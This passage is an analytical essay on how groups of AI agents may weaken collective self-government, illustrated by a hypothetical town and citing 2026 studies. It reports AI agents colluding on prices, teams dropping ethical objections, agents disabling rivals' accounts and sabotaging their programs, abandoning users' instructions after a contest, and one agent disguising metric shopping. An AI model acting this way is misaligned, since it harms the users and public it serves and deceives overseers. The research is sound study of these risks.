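Pricing agents can serve their own users well at everyone else's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and responded to a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language models also reached high prices, quickly and without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the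 wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went.

Suppose the agents of a town's two bakeries settle on £3 a loaf when competition would have brought the price to £2.50. A household that buys 100 loaves a year pays £50 more. Each baker can check every decision their agent made and find nothing to object to. The households took no part in setting the price, and Krier's remedy would be for their own agents to organise a buyers' club. None of these experiments gave buyers that option, so they test his account of the problem better than they test his remedy.

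### From a poor deal to a lost rule

A town that pays too much for bread is worse off, but it still governs itself as long as it can change the rules for bakers. Competition law has traditionally focused on agreements between firms, and two pricing agents that never communicate may not have one. If lawmakers can notice this gap and rewrite the law, the high prices are an ordinary policy problem. High prices would weaken self-government only if they also reduced people's control over the rules. None of the market experiments let participants change the rules, so they provide no direct evidence about whether unequal agents would weaken that control.

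Unequal bargaining weakens collective self-government most directly when a contract binds later decisions. Suppose the developer's agent adds a clause requiring the council to pay compensation if it restricts building anywhere in the valley during the next forty years, and the council's weaker agent fails to see how much that could cost. The £900,000 the town lost on the price is a one-time loss, but the clause would affect every planning vote for a generation, including votes by people who were children when the council signed it.

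Profits can also pay for political influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. If the developer stands to gain £900,000 from a rule that favours it, it could spend nearly that much defending the rule, while each resident has only £75 at stake. When joining a campaign costs a resident £80 in time, nobody has a financial reason to join. If assistants reduce that to £5, the residents could in principle raise £840,000 and fight on almost equal terms. This is Krier's coalition applied to politics. Each resident would still do better by letting the others pay. A developer that deals with 200 such towns has £180 million at stake in the same rule, so the towns would also have to organise with one another.

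Companies that own marketplaces may also weaken collective self-government by controlling which agents people can use there. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent may work better there, but it may also steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. If the platform blocks all other agents, residents can't use a loyal one there, however good it is, and the platform has made a rule for the market that they never voted on. Residents still govern themselves if a legislature can order the platform to admit other agents, which Shahidi and colleagues think regulators may need to do.

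Dependence on one company could also weaken a town's self-government, without any bargain or lobbying. If the company pays most of the town's taxes and runs the software the council uses, councillors may drop a proposal as soon as the company mentions leaving. Company towns had this problem long before AI. According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, residents would now have less leverage than they had in those towns, because a company that no longer needs their labour has little to fear from a strike.

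People might resist well before that point. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that worsens the problem, not feedback that slows it. He expects people to organise for and against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some trends to reverse. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and who think intervention is still possible. But they say much more about the pressures to adopt AI than about the movements that might resist it, and a forecast of lasting loss depends on those movements failing.

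Resistance also depends on people knowing that something is wrong. They easily notice when a factory closes or a council ignores a vote. In Project Deal, though, the people with weaker agents were about as content as everyone else, and could have learned that they had done worse only by comparing results with colleagues. Similarly, the residents of one town that sold its wood for £2.6 million wouldn't know whether they had done worse than the next town until somebody looked up what it got.

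## Testing groups of assistants, and remedies with their costs

A town can compare its price with its neighbour's only after both have sold. Developers could catch some problems before they release an assistant, but they mostly test assistants alone, with one user at a time. Experiments from 2026 show that a model can behave quite differently when it works alongside copies of itself. In most of them, the agents shared one task instead of each serving a different person, so the results are only indirect evidence about the town.

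### The same model, alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same 12 tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks, based on cases in which American regulators had acted against a company, required a consultant's proposal on a business problem. The other two required software.

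With Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 on principles taken from Claude's constitution, and the teams scored 2.9 points lower on average. Some single agents refused the job, which earned them a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.3 points with the refusals excluded. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

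Ethical concerns got lost when the teams divided the work. Agents with a broad role tended to raise objections, while an agent asked only for a financial projection supplied one. When an agent objected, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the agent drafting the proposal heard mostly from agents willing to go along.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical shortfall was much smaller on some tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 for a program that recommends news articles. Shen and colleagues found no consistent shortfall with two GPT models, though one of them scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

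Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause, using the two software tasks and five Claude models. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than an average of $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient even with no unnecessary treatment, so no program could meet both goals.

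Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points with the two weakest models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

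Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Single agents' programs scored 24 points higher than the teams' programs, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This explanation fit the news task less well.

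A single agent doesn't necessarily strike the right balance between catching cases and limiting wasted money, since a program that treats everybody catches every case but wastes a great deal. Still, a hospital that tests one agent and then deploys a team would get a very different balance without choosing it.

### Agents with separate views or instructions

In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, agents had no task to divide. Fifty copies of a model took turns choosing between two opinions, such as mandatory and voluntary voting, and each saw only a list of what the others currently supported. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

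½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where m is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, h is the model's own leaning, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.)

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 4% of the time. About 96% of the group can then support an opinion that each member mildly disfavours, and this can last for a very long time. When β is 2, a group can get stuck this way whenever the leaning h is weaker than about 0.27.

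De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. The trap existed for more than 60% of the pairs with one Gemma model, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. In one run, 35 agents that never changed their answer joined 50 others and switched the group to the opposite opinion, which the group kept after the 35 left.

This looks like a small-scale loss of the capacity to revise a judgment. But the "misaligned" opinion is only the one the model doesn't favour by default, and it may be just as good. The agents also had no arguments, no memory and no users. An assistant that reported its own user's view would probably be much harder to sway.

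Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) come closer to the town's situation. In one, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties, and then voted. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups using Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The resident who found the mistake in the drainage survey has such a fact, and her assistant might mention it once and then give way to the apparent consensus.

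In the other experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. All the models soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs. Even so, 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

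In many of the truces, the agents asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, though, they held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". A contest is better than sabotage, but if these agents had served three real users, two of them would have had their instructions abandoned because of a contest they had never agreed to.

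### Whether alignment composes

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites several such studies to argue that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not itself be aligned. If a model's alignment is the reason for thinking it safe to deploy, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other models. If the group needs a separate test, the assurance about each model does not extend to the group. Even a group that passes will then deal with people, institutions and other groups, and each level needs its own check.

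Großmann concedes that the studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A critic could therefore reply, as Christiano did about the automated companies, that properly aligned agents would have found a way to behave well together. The results with Opus 4.5 give this reply some support.

The example of Ana's and Ben's forty-page submissions is enough to show that a guarantee to each user does not guarantee a good result for the group. It can't show how often the group suffers, which is what people in a town would want to know.

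Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about institutions in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*. They are concerned with a society's capacity to express its own interests and realise them through accountable institutions, which is close to collective self-government. This capacity can suffer even if no model breaks a rule, so they want researchers to test public channels under heavy load instead of examining one reply at a time.

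### A population test for the vote on the wood

A population test runs many assistants together, varies the conditions and measures what happens to the group. The number of assistants has to vary because results from small groups can differ from those in larger ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents were repeatedly matched at random and earned points when both chose the same word from two options. The whole population usually settled on one word. A Llama model on its own favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". With a Qwen model and two other words, group size still affected the outcome at around 10,000 agents, slightly below the town's population. Flint and colleagues could simulate such large groups because they had recorded the model's probable answer in every possible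 situation, which is practical only for very simple choices.

Testers should also vary the mix of models and the messages that everyone receives, since a one-sentence warning was enough to crowd a road. For the vote on the wood, they might simulate towns of 20, 200 and 2,000 residents. Residents would have no assistants, all use the same model, or divide themselves among three models. They would get the drainage survey alone, with a summary, or with a summary and a forecast of the vote.

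These choices make 27 combinations. With 30 runs of each, about the number Srinivasan and colleagues used, the margin of error on a percentage could be as large as 18 points. With 400 runs of each, as in Anthropic's test of group votes, it would be at most 5 points, but the whole test would take 10,800 runs.

Each capacity of self-government needs its own measure. For forming judgments, testers could plant a mistake in the survey and record how often residents make it public before the vote. For making decisions that take effect, they could record how often the council follows the vote to sell or keep the wood. For revising decisions, they could correct the survey after a vote to sell and, in runs where most residents want a second vote, record how often they get one before the sale goes through. The table uses invented results to show how to read such a test.

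| Percentage of runs in which ... | No assistants | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| residents publicise the mistake before the vote | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| the council carries out the result | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| residents get the second vote they want | 85 | 40 | 80 |

With one model, the fall from 50% to 30% would mean worse decisions, which the town might still correct. The fall from 85% to 40% would be more serious, because residents who knew about the mistake would often be unable to act on it. A single score for how often the town made the right decision would not show this difference.

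The column without assistants is the reference here, but a town might reasonably choose another. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes the deliberative poll as a reference for how AI should influence opinions. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, three-quarters about policy and the rest about travel as a control.

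Across 65 proposals, the conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, a difference that average opinions alone would not reveal.

Simulated residents are a weak substitute for real ones. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with people in 12 citizens' assemblies, using 1,980 runs on the same topics. Before any discussion, the agents' views were about a third as far apart as the people's. A town simulated with such agents might crowd towards one option when real residents would not, as happened on the two roads. Testers should therefore repeat at least the smaller versions with people.

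Finally, the test should report who is left worse off. Suppose the council introduces longer forms because most residents have assistants to fill them in. The 10,800 residents with assistants each save three hours a year, while the 1,200 without them each lose five. The average saving is 2.2 hours per resident, so a report that gave only the average would leave out the residents who lost time.

### Putting one agent in charge

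Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to make teams behave more like single agents. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements and make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. Coordinators and team leads also improved the use of shared budgets. These arrangements work partly because one agent can overrule the others.

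That is acceptable in a software team whose members all work for the same employer. In the town, a coordinator that divided up the planning clerk's ten hours would decide whose objections she studied. Whoever wrote its instructions would hold that power. This could be the council, the clerk or the software supplier, and residents can vote out only the council. A mistake in the instructions would affect everyone at once, and a developer who wanted to influence the process would need to influence only one agent.

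The council could publish the coordinator's priorities, confine it to one task and let its appointment lapse each year unless councillors renewed it. Residents also need a way to complain that bypasses the coordinator. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to replace it would have to ask it for a place on the clerk's schedule. These safeguards use up some of the time the coordinator saves. If each complaint takes the clerk 15 minutes, 40 complaints would fill her ten hours.

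### Using several models

Using several models avoids giving one agent so much power, but it may add less variety than it appears to. When Flechtner drew a group's agents from different companies' models, the average distance between their views rose from about 6.5 to 9.5 on his measure, compared with 18.8 for people. The studies of correlated errors also found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

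Using several models can still help if somebody acts on their disagreements. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies run different models on the same material, compare the results and remain able to change suppliers. Suppose three models sort the 4,000 letters about the wood and disagree about 8% of them. At three minutes each, the clerk would need 16 hours to read those 320 letters, which is more than she has. She could accept the majority result instead, but then a letter that only one model marked as important would go unread.

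Control over the models stays mostly with the companies that make them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that developers write the rules on what their models will discuss, refuse or treat as legitimate, so a government that buys a model gets those rules too. Buying from three companies gives the town some leverage over each, but its residents still don't write any of the rules.

### Making each assistant count other people

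Developers could instead train every assistant to give weight to bystanders. In the simulated grids, this protected the bystander but left the user somewhat worse off. The developer would probably choose the weight, and so decide for every town how far Ben's interests should limit what Ana's assistant does for her. If users could turn the weight off, the people who gained most from ignoring their neighbours would have the strongest reason to turn it off.

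The example of the coders who were all responsible for safety also shows that telling every agent to look after the whole system can fail if each has only a small part of the work and no authority over the rest. Großmann notes a related difficulty with training agents to preserve the ability to carry out future tasks. Such training can reduce side effects in controlled settings but is much harder to apply in an open society.

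The council could help by publishing a daily count of the letters the clerk already has, which would cost almost nothing and leave each resident free to decide. But thousands of assistants might all hold their letters on a busy day and send them on the next quiet one.

### Rules set by institutions

An institution's options depend on whose agents are involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents may interact on the open internet with no central authority.

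The council can instruct its own agents directly and set conditions for using its planning website, such as a one-page limit. It has much less power over deals that two residents' assistants make elsewhere. Reid and colleagues do not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents.

Residents can remove elected councillors more easily than anyone else who might control a remedy. But officials in an overloaded office are tempted to write rules that reduce their own workload, such as fees that deter poorer people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest instead a privacy-protecting check that a real person is behind each submission. This would stop one person from sending thousands of letters, but it would not help a clerk who had received one sincere letter from each of 4,000 people.

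They also consider the view that societies will adapt by themselves, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that AI is developing too fast for institutions to adjust at their usual pace. That may be right for courts and national agencies, which often need new legislation before they can change their rules. A town council can rely more on trial and error, because it can introduce a page limit on written comments at its next meeting and drop it a month later if the limit deters people the council wants to hear from.

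### Letting AI mediate the discussion

A page limit makes letters easier to read but doesn't help residents understand one another. AI-mediated deliberation is meant to do that for more people than human mediators could. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024). It drafts a statement for a group, participants rate the draft, and the system revises it. In their experiments, participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

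Flechtner doesn't dispute that result but questions how much it proves. People may rank a statement highly because its wording suits them all, without understanding one another's reasons. For example, supporters and opponents of the sale could both endorse "The town should meet its housing needs while protecting families from floods" and still disagree about the sale as much as before.

He also recommends measuring whether people in the group who have similar reasons also have similar preferences. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the possible policies, before and after the discussion. For each pair of people, the measure compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are. Two people can score well while disagreeing about the wood, as long as they disagree about the considerations to a similar degree.

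On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, discussion raised the scores of the 12 human assemblies by about 0.10 on average. Groups of AI agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained only about 0.03, and their scores fell on some ethically contested topics, though their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as the people's. This result is a reason not to let agents deliberate in residents' place. It is much weaker evidence against using a machine to mediate between residents, because the AI groups contained no people and Flechtner did not test mediation.

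Other projects use models to speak for people missing from a discussion. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents personas based on real assembly members' answers. With these personas, the agents started with views further apart than people's usually are, but discussion still did not improve their score. An agent playing an absent young family might add a useful argument to the debate about the wood, but the council would have little reason to count it as the family's considered opinion.

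Residents' control over an AI mediator depends largely on who sets the question. If the council asks how to spend the money from the sale, the mediator can find excellent common ground on spending even though residents never got to decide whether to sell. The council also chooses whom to invite and when to stop revising, unless residents insist on a say in both. Residents would also need to see the objections left out of each draft. Otherwise, the mediator could produce a statement that everyone likes but that omits the objection from councillors who think the drainage survey is wrong.
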